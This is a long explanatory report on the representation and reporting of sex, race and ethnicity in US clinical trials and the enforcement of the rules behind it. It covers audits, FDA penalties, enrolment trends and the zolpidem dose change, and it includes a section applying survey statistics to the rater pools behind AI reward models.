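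A mistake of this kind affected women's care. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. Only 179 were women, and the subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin would not protect them from stroke. The FDA approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Because the trial included some women, it seemed to settle a question that the all-male study of doctors left open. The NIH's "valid analysis", which does not need high statistical power, can mislead in the same way if readers treat a small group's result as final.

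### Many labels from few raters

Each trial participant usually supplies one main result, but a rater may supply thousands of labels, all of which reflect that person's habits, such as a dislike of swearing or a taste for long answers. Survey interviewers pose a similar problem because they can influence all the answers they collect. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) treat raters' effects on labels as the equivalent of these interviewer effects.

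Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels from each rater, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in labels that comes from lasting differences between raters. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who did the rating, and if it is 1, each rater always gives the same answer, so only their first label is informative. The total number of labels divided by the design effect is the number of independent labels, each from a different person, that would estimate the average opinion equally well.

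If ρ is 0.1, 4,000 labels from 4 raters who gave 1,000 each have a design effect of 100.9 and are equivalent to about 40 independent labels. The same number from 400 raters who gave 10 each has a design effect of 1.9 and is equivalent to about 2,100. Asking the four raters for more labels would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent labels can never exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 40. On the same assumption, labels from the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT could never be equivalent to more than about 400 independent ones.

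The true value of ρ depends on the task, and is probably close to zero for checking arithmetic and higher for judging whether a joke is offensive. The four raters' labels may cover 4,000 different prompts, which helps a model learn what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one, but they provide little evidence of how a fifth person would judge those answers.

The number of raters matters even more for a small group. A group that makes up a tenth of a 40-person pool has only four raters. Researchers could learn those four people's tastes precisely from thousands of labels and still learn little about the wider group. With only one rater from the group, nobody could separate the group's views from that person's.

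Many raters can judge the same outputs, whereas a patient can usually receive only one of the treatments in a trial. Researchers can therefore compare groups of raters without worrying that one group saw harder examples. Developers often give up this advantage to cover more material. Eckman and colleagues put the usual number at about three raters per item, spread over thousands of items. If a developer assigned raters at random, a group making up a tenth of a large pool would have no rater on 73 percent of items. It would have two or more of the three raters, enough to win a majority vote, on fewer than 3 percent.

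### How the mix of raters changes a reward model

Even a developer with thousands of raters must decide how many labels come from each group, because the mix can reverse what a model learns. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, gives the Bradley-Terry formula in full. If r(X) and r(Y) are the reward model's scores for two outputs, then:

probability that a rater prefers X = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

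Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even split, and a positive gap means most raters prefer X.

Suppose group A prefers X in 60 percent of comparisons and group B prefers it in 20 percent. A standard reward model is trained without annotator identities, so it fits a single reward gap between X and the alternative to all the judgments. If B supplies a share q of the labels, the pooled preference for X is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.6 − 0.4q.

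| Share of labels from group B | Pooled preference for X | Score gap, r(X) − r(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

Once group B supplies more than a quarter of the labels, the reward model scores Y higher. B can outweigh a group almost three times its size because B's members agree with one another more. Changing the mix cannot satisfy both groups, because whichever response scores higher, the majority of one group prefers the other.

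The result depends on each group's share of the labels, not its share of the raters. If B made up a fifth of the raters but each of its members supplied twice as many labels as a member of A, B would supply a third of the labels and the model would favour Y. A reader who saw only the number of raters in each group would expect the opposite result.

The next stage of training can exaggerate a slight preference. Lambert points out that developers optimise hard against this one number, which is also affected by the raters' culture and even the design of the rating screen. If 52 percent of labels favour X, the finished model may produce answers like X far more than 52 percent of the time.

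### Does a sample need to resemble the population?

Epidemiologists, who study the causes and spread of disease, have debated for decades whether their samples should be representative. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argue that representativeness is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study. Immunologists who experiment on hamsters, for example, deliberately choose very unusual animals rather than a typical selection. In their view, a representative sample describes a particular population, whereas scientists seek general statements about nature, which come from careful comparisons that rule out other explanations.

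Several replies largely agreed. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, observed that doctors rely on trials done years earlier in other countries, without assuming that the participants resembled their own patients. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, added that a representative sample soon goes out of date. For instance, research on how pregnancy affects adult disease must rely on women who were pregnant more than 20 years earlier.

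In the main dissent, *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?*, Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013) warned that studies of volunteers can produce false evidence about causes. In one large American volunteer study, heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. Heavy drinkers who join a health study may be unusually healthy in other ways.

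Later evidence from UK Biobank supports this warning. Only 5.5 percent of the people invited to join this health study did so. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 associations among its participants with the same associations in census data. All 21 differed, and a few were reversed. For example, older participants were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health. Giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteered removed 87 percent of the bias on average. Even so, the study's 491,268 participants provided only about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000 people.

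Randomised trials are less vulnerable because chance assigns the treatment after people have volunteered, but the mix of participants still affects the average result if the treatment's effect varies. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in younger patients and 4 in older ones. A trial in which a fifth of participants are older would find an average drop of 8.8 points, while a clinic where 70 percent of patients are older should expect 5.8. Two other epidemiologists, Stang and Jöckel, argued that representative samples help in such cases. In *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher, 2014), the original team replied that researchers interested in subgroups should design the study around them. The sample-size formula supports that reply for detecting a difference between subgroups, but predicting the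 average benefit in a clinic also requires knowing what share of its patients belongs to each subgroup.

Both sides accept an exception that covers preference data meant to capture public opinion. Rothman and colleagues concede that representativeness may be essential for opinion polls, and Elwood calls it critical when a study measures how common something is. In the example of groups A and B, the goal is to measure the share of people who prefer X, not to find a law of nature that a careful comparison within an unrepresentative sample could reveal.

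Even a very large sample needs to be representative. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 that collected 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A carefully run panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

A developer may also want to know what a small group thinks, which calls for recruiting extra members of it. Weighting the labels allows this while still representing users as a whole. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of a chatbot's users but half of its raters. The unweighted labels favour Y, but if the developer weights them to match the users, the preference for X returns to 56 percent. This requires a record of which group gave each label and an estimate of each group's share of users. Machine learning researchers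 typically make no such correction, according to Eckman and colleagues. Weighting also cannot fully correct for raters who are untypical of their own group, or make a sample of four people adequate.

The average opinion is the wrong target for some tasks, such as checking medical claims, and it can be wrong for safety ratings too. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe even though they harm gay people. A perfectly representative pool would reproduce that majority's judgment, so a developer trying to prevent the harm would need to give more weight to gay people's ratings.

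## Audits of how far the trial rules were followed

Since ClinicalTrials.gov opened its results database in 2008, US trials have become much more likely to report participants' race or ethnicity. Few report whether the treatment worked equally well in each group, and among breast cancer trials the share that do has fallen. Audit figures for both requirements vary widely, depending on whether the auditors checked journal articles or registry records and on which trials they counted.

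### Three audits of federally funded trials

Stacie Geller and co-authors examined journal articles from 2004, 2009 and 2015 to see whether federally funded researchers were following the 1993 law. The first audit, by Geller, Adams and Carnes (2006), covered 69 articles, according to *Sex Distribution of Study Samples*, a later study of biomechanics research. *Time for gender mainstreaming in editorial policies* reports that in the 46 trials that enrolled both sexes, women made up 37 percent of participants on average, and 24 percent in drug trials.

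In the second audit, *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials*, Geller, Koch and colleagues (2011) found 512 articles on randomised trials in nine prominent medical journals. They excluded trials that had no federal funding, had begun before 1994 or did not analyse individual people, which left 86 articles. Of these, 79 percent gave the number of participants by race or ethnicity, but only 36 percent offered any analysis by race or ethnicity. Only a quarter of the 56 trials with both sexes reported any outcome by sex. Three of the 86 articles warned that a lack of diversity might limit how widely their results applied.

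The third audit, *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018), started from 782 trials in 14 journals and kept the 142 that were the main report of an NIH-funded US trial. Of the 107 trials that enrolled both sexes, 26 percent either reported an outcome by sex or adjusted for sex in their statistics. Of all 142, 13 percent analysed or reported outcomes by race or ethnicity. The median share of women was 46 percent, up from 37 percent in the second audit, but Geller and colleagues found no statistically significant change since the earlier audits in inclusion, analysis or reporting. They concluded that the NIH's policies had not significantly increased the reporting of results by group and recommended strong journal policies instead.

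One audit covered only 56 mixed-sex trials and the next only 107, so they could easily have missed a real rise of ten percentage points. The figures for race fell from 36 to 13 percent. A fall that large would have been statistically significant, so the two audits probably counted different things as an analysis by race.

A missing analysis does not always mean that researchers broke a rule. The NIH applies its "valid analysis" requirement to Phase 3 trials, but the 2009 audit did not exclude other phases. Until the December 2017 amendment, researchers could also describe the analysis to the NIH and leave it out of their article. The 26 percent figure for sex is generous, however, because it counts trials that adjusted for sex. Adjustment removes the influence of having more women in one treatment group than in another, but it doesn't show readers whether the treatment worked better for women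 or for men.

### Race and ethnicity in the registry

Registry records allow much larger audits than journal articles do, and they include trials whose results no journal published. *Race/ethnicity reporting and representation in US clinical trials* (Turner, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022) analysed 20,692 US-only trials, with about 4.76 million participants, that entered the registry between March 2000 and March 2020 and had posted results. Only 43 percent of the trials reported any information on race or ethnicity, whereas 98 percent of the trials registered after the 2007 law reported participants' sex.

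The share of trials that reported any race or ethnicity data rose from 26 percent (599 of 2,334) of those registered in 2008 to 91 percent (194 of 213) of those registered in 2018. Turner and colleagues also counted trials that reported all five of the main groups (White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian and American Indian), and that share rose from 11 to 41 percent. It was lower because a trial counted as reporting race even if its table listed only White, Black and "other" participants. Hispanic or Latino participants were left out most often. Of the trials that reported any race or ethnicity data, 62 percent gave a figure for them.

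The 2018 figure needs some caution because it covers only short trials whose sponsors posted results promptly. Turner and colleagues collected their data in March 2020, so a trial registered in 2018 had to recruit its participants, finish and post its results within about two years to be included. Sponsors who post results quickly may also fill in the form more carefully, in which case the eventual figure for all trials registered in 2018 would be lower. Sample size is a smaller concern, since 213 trials give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

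Reporting also depended on who funded the trial. Among trials registered after the 2007 law, 58 percent of those with US government funding and no industry partner reported race or ethnicity, compared with 44 percent of industry trials and 44 percent of academic ones. After Turner and colleagues adjusted for 11 other features, including a trial's size, phase and year, the odds that an industry trial reported these data were 0.42 times those of a government-funded trial. If a government-funded trial had an even chance of reporting race or ethnicity, an otherwise similar industry trial would have a chance of about 30 percent. The figure for academic trials was almost the same. These differences are consistent with the NIH's grant conditions having some effect, although government-funded researchers may also differ in ways the adjustment could not capture.

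More recent data show that reporting kept improving, but at a lower level than Turner found. *Racial and Ethnic Diversity in Clinical Studies Reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, 2009-2024* (Aziz, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) covers 58,163 studies with posted results. The share that reported both race and ethnicity rose from 7.4 percent in 2013 to 54.6 percent in 2024. Requiring both made the test stricter than Turner's main one. The sample also included studies from other countries, where US categories may make little sense, and observational studies, in which researchers assign no treatment. Phase 4 trials were the least likely to report race and ethnicity.

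The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. The Milken Institute, a US think tank, compared trials that finished in the three years before and the three years after the Final Rule and its NIH counterpart took effect. The share reporting participants' ethnicity rose from 14.4 to 23.9 percent, with faster growth among NIH-funded studies. The percentages are probably this low because the institute counted every finished trial, including those that had posted no results. Counting every trial is more useful for a doctor who wants to know how often the information exists, while counting only posted results shows how well sponsors fill in the form.

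It is hard to say how much of the improvement the Final Rule caused. Reporting had been growing for years before the rule took effect in January 2017, and the NIH introduced its own reporting policy at nearly the same time. *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Dementia Clinical Trials Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* does describe a sharp break. All the trials in its sample that gave no race or ethnicity data dated from 2000 to 2015, and reporting was complete from 2016. That timing fits the rule, which the government published in September 2016, but would also fit other pressures of the same period.

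Race reporting in general medical journals changed little between 2015 and 2019. *Reporting of Participant Race, Sex, and Socioeconomic Status in Randomized Clinical Trials* sampled 688 randomised trials and found that 47.6 percent of those published in 2015 reported race, compared with 51.4 percent in 2019, a difference that chance could easily produce. More than 98 percent reported sex in both years, and fewer than 15 percent reported socioeconomic status, which none of the US rules requires. Reporting in Alzheimer's trials improved more, over a longer period. *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics in Alzheimer Disease* found that 28 percent of trials from 1992 to 2006 reported race or ethnicity, compared with 60 percent from 2007 to 2024, although the earlier figure comes from only 36 trials.

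### Free text against fixed fields

Researchers design their own baseline table for a journal article, but they enter results in ClinicalTrials.gov through a form that offers the NIH's standard racial categories as one option. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* (Lee, Narang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for children's trials whose NIH grants ended between 2017 and 2019, and found 363 trials. By June 2022, 155 of these had no results in either a journal or the registry, so nobody outside the research teams could see who had taken part. Of the other 208, 185 had results in a journal article and 82 in the registry, including 59 with both.

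| | Journal articles | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any information on race | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| *Of those that gave race:* | | |
| Used the NIH's categories | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| Gave a figure for White participants | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| Gave a figure for Black participants | 85.6% | 97.4% |
| Gave a figure for Asian participants | 34.4% | 90.9% |
| Gave a figure for American Indian or Alaska Native participants | 23.8% | 89.6% |
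| Gave a figure for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander participants | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| *Of those that gave race or ethnicity:* | | |
| Stated who supplied the information | 56.3% | 0% |

The two sources look similar on the first line but differ in their categories. The articles classified race in 43 different ways, and only three of the 160 articles that gave race used the NIH's categories. The most common scheme was Black, White or other, and 12 articles gave a figure only for White participants. A reviewer combining these trials could not recover the number of Asian children from a column headed "other", which might include them in one article and exclude them in the next.

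Some of the gap could reflect differences between the trials, since most of the trials with articles had no results in the registry. *Race and Ethnicity Representation in Phase 2/3 Oncology Clinical Trial Publications* (Taparra, Benavente and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing cancer trials' articles with the same trials' registry entries. The articles were significantly less likely than the registry entries to report American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Of the 364 articles, published in four leading journals between 2012 and 2022, 71 percent reported some race or ethnicity data. Only 14 percent gave a figure for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and 8 percent for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. The research teams had often collected these numbers but merged or dropped them when they wrote the article.

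The last line of the table illustrates a drawback of fixed fields, which is that people filling in a form tend to supply little beyond what it asks for. Just over half of the articles that gave race or ethnicity stated where the information came from, usually a parent, but none of the registry entries did. The source matters because an observer's guess is often wrong, which is why the NIH prefers participants to identify their own race.

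A form can also give sponsors too much freedom in how they report data. Cahan and Anand (2017), in *Second thoughts on the final rule*, studied 16,660 registry entries from before the Final Rule and found 178 formats for age and 49 for gender. One sponsor might enter a mean age in years, another a median in months, and a third the number of people in each age band. A computer can't easily combine these entries, even though a person can read them all. Sponsors could also add their own characteristics, and 85 percent of the 8,161 they added appeared only once in the registry.

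One clear advantage of articles was their detail. In 30 trials that Cahan and Anand checked by hand, the article described an average of 13.6 baseline characteristics, compared with 6.6 in the registry entry. They proposed that every sponsor report a small core of data in a uniform format and be free to add anything else in any form. The officials who wrote the Final Rule had favoured flexibility. Cahan and Anand acknowledged that stricter formats might discourage some sponsors from reporting, but thought sponsors might make the effort if it made the registry more useful.

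### Reporting race without analysing by it

Most US breast cancer trials published in 2022 reported participants' race or ethnicity, but few followed the guidelines on how to report it. In *Examining the Representation of Minority Race and Ethnicity Groups*, Dimaano, Castillo and colleagues (2026) reviewed every US breast cancer trial they could find that was published as a full article between 2012 and 2022, 1,068 in all. The share reporting race or ethnicity rose from 69 percent in 2012 to 2016 to 79 percent in 2017 to 2022, and reached 92 percent in 2022 alone. Only 18 percent of the 2022 trials met the American Medical Association's 2021 guidelines, which advise authors to name specific groups, avoid labels such as "non-White" and explain how they identified participants' race.

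Of the 785 trials that reported race or ethnicity, 68 (8.7 percent) used it in analysing outcomes. This share fell from 11.6 percent in the earlier period to 5.5 percent in the later one. The share of all trials that did such an analysis also fell, from 8.0 to 4.4 percent, so the decline cannot be explained only by more trials reporting race or ethnicity and enlarging the denominator.

Analysis by race was rarest in trials of cancer treatments. Dimaano and colleagues found it in 12 of the 278 treatment trials that reported race, compared with 29 of 196 trials of psychosocial support, such as patient education. Five of 61 Phase 3 trials included it, and no Phase 1 trials did. Many research teams had good reason to leave it out, since a trial with a handful of Black or Hispanic patients cannot produce a useful comparison. Three-quarters of the trials that reported race had no participants from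 at least one of the four largest groups.

Still, small trials could publish results for each group without testing for differences between the groups. The law's weak standard for a "valid analysis" makes sense only if other researchers can combine these results, and the breast cancer articles suggest that they rarely can.

### Who checks, and what penalties they have used

According to the NIH, the outside experts who score grant applications must now lower an application's score if its plan for including women and minorities is unacceptable. This reverses the practice that the GAO criticised in 1990. Once a trial is under way, NIH staff monitor its enrolment through annual progress reports. For Phase 3 trials, they also check on the analyses by sex, race and ethnicity.

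*Plans and Enrollment Often Fell Short for Underrepresented Groups* (2024), a report by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which audits the NIH, reviewed a random sample of NIH-funded Phase 3 trials. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, puts the sample at 30 trials. A third had not planned to include all racial and ethnic groups. The law permits that if there is a good reason, but slightly more than half of all the trials in the sample lacked the required explanation of whom they planned to enrol and why. These fractions are rough because the sample was small, but they show that the NIH had funded trials without information that its own policy required. HHS OIG also found that the NIH's monitoring had done little to improve enrolment. The NIH accepted the report's recommendations, and by January 2026 HHS OIG had marked all of them as implemented.

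An earlier HHS OIG audit, published in August 2022, examined whether researchers had posted trial results as required. It covered all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The NIH took little action against those responsible and continued to fund their new research. Withholding grants is its most powerful penalty, but the threat means little if researchers see that late or missing results do not affect their funding. The NIH agreed to tighten its procedures, and HHS OIG closed its recommendations in March 2023.

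The FDA enforces the registry law in stages, according to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page. It first asks the sponsor, in a Pre-Notice, to correct a possible violation. If the sponsor does not, the FDA can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance. A sponsor that still has not complied 30 days later faces daily fines, which could reach about $3.7 million over a year.

Few cases have gone beyond the first stage. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal Notices since 2021. The FDA has never imposed a fine, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a 2026 article by TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results. Another campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the agency to issue more notices and impose fines. In response,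 the FDA agreed in 2024 to publish its Pre-Notices but would not commit to fines, saying the choice was at its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or had not passed the registry's quality checks. The FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold thought that most failures had more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover or a sponsor that no longer existed.

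The FDA searched the registry for trials that probably fell under the law and were more than a year past the end of data collection on their main outcome, then sent automated emails. The emails asked for voluntary compliance and carried no penalty. TranspariMED, which had suggested this approach, argues that the law is badly written because the FDA must search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. Automated emails avoid this work by leaving sponsors to check their own obligations. According to an independent tracker, 21.5 percent of results are missing, eight percentage points below the FDA's own estimate.

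Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the messages to get hundreds of missing results posted, as he says similar prompts from European regulators have done. Others doubt that reminders are enough. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania urged the FDA to start issuing fines. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and publicly name those that still have not posted their results.

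Even perfect enforcement of this law would leave some demographic gaps, because sponsors that never asked participants about race would have no race data to post. Sponsors also send the FDA annual counts, but these are not public, so outside auditors cannot check how complete they are.

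## Did the rules change enrolment and care?

Women now make up about half the participants in the trials behind new US drugs, and the share of participants from racial and ethnic minorities in US trials has risen slowly. No known study shows that the reporting rules caused either change, and none links the rules to better health. The best-known dosing change, for the sleeping pill zolpidem, is still disputed.

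### Trends in enrolment

*Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* reports that women were 37 percent of participants in the trials behind drug approvals in 2014, 57 percent in 2019 and around 50 percent in 2022 and 2023. 2014 is a poor starting point for measuring change, because *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* found equal numbers of men and women in the trials behind approvals from 2011 to 2013. The yearly figure also depends on which drugs the FDA approves, since trials for bone disease enrol mostly women. In trials for cancer and for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine disorders, women's share has stayed near 40 percent.

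The registry study by Turner and colleagues found that the median share of participants from minority groups grew by 1.7 percent a year, measured relative to the previous year's share rather than in percentage points. At that rate, a share of 20 percent would take about 19 years to reach 27.6 percent, the study's census benchmark. That benchmark is low because it leaves out Hispanic people who identify as White.

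The gap varied by group. In trials that reported all five main groups, the median Hispanic share was 6.0 percent, compared with 16.3 percent of the population. The median Black share was 10.0 percent, not significantly below the population's 12.6 percent, but about a fifth of these trials had no Black participants.

*Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials* (Buffenstein, Kaneakua and colleagues, 2023) found less progress across 2,977 trials that began between 2008 and 2019. The shares of women and Hispanic people rose, but no racial group's share changed significantly. The Hispanic share rose from 9.1 percent in 2008 to 18.7 percent in 2016, then fell.

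*Racial and Ethnic Disparities Among Participants* (Grant, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared participants in 96 US Phase 3 cancer trials with patients who had the same disease, which is a fairer test than comparing them with the census. In the typical trial, the White share was 6.8 percentage points higher than among patients, the Black share 2.6 points lower and the Hispanic share 4.7 points lower. These gaps were about the same in trials from before 2005 and trials from after 2010.

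### Government-funded and company trials

If the NIH's inclusion condition works, government-funded trials should be more diverse than industry trials, which face no such condition. Turner and colleagues found that the share of Black participants was 26 percent lower in industry trials than in otherwise similar government-funded ones. At that rate, if 10 percent of participants in a government-funded trial were Black, 7.4 percent would be in a similar industry trial.

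However, their adjustment did not account for which disease a trial studied or where it recruited. The share of Black participants was only 12 percent lower in academic trials without government funding than in government-funded ones. Both kinds often recruit at university hospitals, so location, rather than the NIH's condition, may explain part of the industry gap. Grant and colleagues compared each trial with patients who had the same cancer and found no significant difference between industry-funded trials and others.

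The most favourable evidence comes from the NIH-funded children's trials that Lee and colleagues studied. Of the 99,652 participants, 18.5 percent were Black and 30.0 percent Hispanic, compared with 13.7 and 25.6 percent of US children. But the study included no earlier or company-funded trials, so it cannot show that NIH policy produced this diversity. Three-quarters of the trials tested behavioural programmes, so the results offer little evidence about drug trials.

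HHS OIG found that NIH-funded researchers often missed their own enrolment goals for underrepresented groups. Of the 12 trials in its small sample that had finished recruiting, ten enrolled fewer people than planned from at least one such group. One trial planned for 144 Black participants and enrolled 74. In all ten, the participants were less diverse than planned, so slow recruitment across all groups does not explain the shortfalls.

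### Black participation and the FDA's action plan

The FDA's five-year action plan, which grew out of the 2012 law, relied mainly on reporting and encouragement. Green, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Despite the FDA's five-year plan, Black patients remain inadequately represented*, used Drug Trials Snapshots to compare trials that started before, during and after the plan. In each period, the median enrolment of Black patients was a third of the level needed for adequate representation.

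Peña, Smith and Getz (2020) found a similar shortage in the pivotal trials for 341 drugs approved from 2007 to 2017. These trials had 24,612 Black participants, compared with the 71,226 expected from disease rates and census figures. The researchers saw little evidence of change around the time of the 2012 law.

An FDA study of five years of approvals reached the opposite conclusion. According to CenterWatch's *FDA: Blacks More Accurately Reflected in Trials*, Black participation was at or above the census level every year. The studies probably disagree because they counted different groups of participants. Turner and colleagues cite an FDA summary in which Black people made up 16 percent of the US participants in trials for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Many of these trials also recruit abroad. If a third of a trial's participants are American, 16 percent of those are Black, and hardly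 any of the rest are, then Black people make up about 5 percent of the whole trial, which is close to the 5.4 percent that Peña and colleagues found. The US figure is a better measure of Black Americans' access to trials, while the worldwide figure better reflects how much evidence exists on Black patients.

Racial and ethnic representation has improved little in more recent cancer trials. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) compared participants in 329 trials behind approvals from 2018 to 2024 with US patients who had the same cancers. Black people's share of participants was about a quarter of their share of patients, and Hispanic people's was about half. Neither ratio improved significantly. Women's representation rose by about 2 percent a year, while that of people aged 65 and over fell slightly.

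### What else could explain the trends

A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate a rule's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. At least four such changes could have altered the enrolment figures.

Growth in the Hispanic share of the US population could account for much of the 1.7 percent annual rise in minority enrolment, though that figure covers other groups too. The share rose from 16.3 percent in 2010 to about 18 percent in 2018, a relative increase of roughly 1.2 percent a year, so trials would have enrolled more Hispanic people even if they had recruited exactly as before.

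**Trials moving abroad.** Hirano, Hanada and Maeda (2026), in *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials*, examined the data behind 92 cancer drug approvals. Between 2013–2016 and 2021–2024, the White share of participants fell from 83.2 to 68.9 percent, and the Asian share rose from 9.3 to 21.4 percent. The share of participants enrolled in Asia rose by almost the same amount, from 7.4 to 19.7 percent, so the increase in Asian participants may reflect where trials were run rather than US diversity policy. The Black share never exceeded 3.3 percent.

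The minority share of study participants can rise because funding or the mix of studies changes, even if no researcher recruits differently. In the National Cancer Institute's *Triennial Report*, the share rose from 25.8 percent in fiscal year 2022 to 38.6 percent in 2024. Much of the rise came from the end of one study with more than 500,000 participants, over 90 percent of them White. In the institute's Phase 3 trials, the share rose from about 29 to 40 percent, largely because a breast cancer screening study enrolled many people abroad. A larger budget for NIMHD, the NIH's institute for minority health, could also raise the NIH's overall figure, because minorities made up more than 70 percent of NIMHD's participants in 2020 and 2021.

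Most early trials in the registry did not report race. More did later, so the later averages cover a different mix of trials. Suppose that government-funded trials always enrol 30 percent minority participants and company trials always enrol 20 percent. If company trials grow from half to three-quarters of those that report race, the average falls from 25 to 22.5 percent. Company trials were in fact less likely to report race and enrolled fewer Black participants, so better reporting may have hidden some real progress.

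None of these studies has a comparison group that could show what enrolment would have been without the rules. The Milken Institute came closest by comparing NIH-funded trials with the average trial, but it measured reporting, not enrolment. This weakness also affects the studies that found no progress. Without the FDA's plan, for example, Black participation might have fallen as companies moved trials abroad.

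The NIH's 2017 amendment applied to new awards from a set date, so researchers could test its effects better by comparing trials funded shortly before and after that date, using company trials of the same diseases to account for wider trends. The start date for compulsory Diversity Action Plans would have provided another cut-off, although sponsors might have hurried to begin enrolling before it, making the two groups of trials less alike.

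### How often group data change a label

Even if enrolment improves, patients benefit only if someone uses the resulting data. One use is to update the drug's label, the FDA-approved instructions for doctors on dosing and risks. There seems to be no systematic count of how often data on sex, race or age have changed a label, but few labels recommend different doses for men and women, according to *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*. Besides zolpidem, its examples of drugs with such labels include desmopressin, a treatment for people who wake at night to urinate.

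Many drugs may work equally well in every group at the same dose, so rare changes in care do not prove that the rules have failed. For other drugs, nobody has the data to tell whether they work equally well. Green and colleagues found that fewer than 20 percent of drugs had any reported data on benefits or side effects in Black patients, and that this share did not improve during the FDA's plan. For the 2011–2013 approvals, by contrast, the FDA's public documents usually included analyses of effectiveness by age, sex and race.

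Some researchers think the FDA could make more use of the evidence it already has. *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, a 2026 statement supported by two US organisations concerned with sex differences and women's health, calls on the agency to review labels regularly for differences between the sexes. It cites zolpidem as an example of what such a review can achieve.

### The zolpidem case

Zolpidem, sold under names including Ambien, entered the US market in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. By 2011 about nine million Americans were getting it from retail pharmacies, and 63 percent of them were women. In January 2013 the FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets and from 12.5 mg to 6.25 mg for the extended-release version. It also wanted labels to suggest that doctors consider the lower doses for men.

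FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) explains the agency's reasoning. Driving simulations and laboratory studies suggested that zolpidem blood levels above about 50 nanograms per millilitre could impair driving enough to raise the risk of an accident. Other studies measured how much zolpidem remained in the blood about eight hours after a dose, when many people would be getting up. The data on ordinary tablets came from about 250 men and 250 women.

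| Dose | Women above the threshold | Men above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tablet, 10 mg | 15% | 3% |
| Extended-release, 12.5 mg | 33% | 25% |
| Extended-release, 6.25 mg | 15% | 5% |

On the ordinary tablet, women were five times as likely as men to exceed the threshold, because their bodies remove zolpidem more slowly. But sex is only a rough guide to risk. Most women on 10 mg were below the threshold, while a quarter of men on the higher extended-release dose exceeded it. The labels approved later in 2013 allowed for this variation. According to the FDA, doctors could raise a woman's dose to the old level if the lower one did not work, and could start a man on either dose.

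*Zolpidem and Gender*, a 2019 analysis, accepts that women clear the drug more slowly but concludes that the evidence does not support giving them a lower dose, which could leave their insomnia undertreated. Women cleared the drug from an average of 236 millilitres of blood plasma per minute and men from 364, a 35 percent difference that body weight did not explain. In some laboratory studies, women were more impaired than men on the same dose. But eight hours after an oral dose, people who had taken zolpidem performed no differently from those on placebo, and driving tests on real roads found no impairment in either sex after an ordinary 10 mg tablet. No clinical trial had shown that the drug's benefits or side effects differed by sex.

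The clearance figures give some support to the worry about undertreatment. A person's total exposure to a drug is roughly the dose divided by the clearance rate, so on 10 mg the average woman's exposure would be 54 percent higher than the average man's. She would need about 6.5 mg (10 × 236/364) to match his exposure, and on 5 mg her exposure would be 23 percent lower than his on 10 mg. But the FDA was trying to protect the minority of women with unusually high drug levels the next morning, not to give the average woman and man the same exposure.

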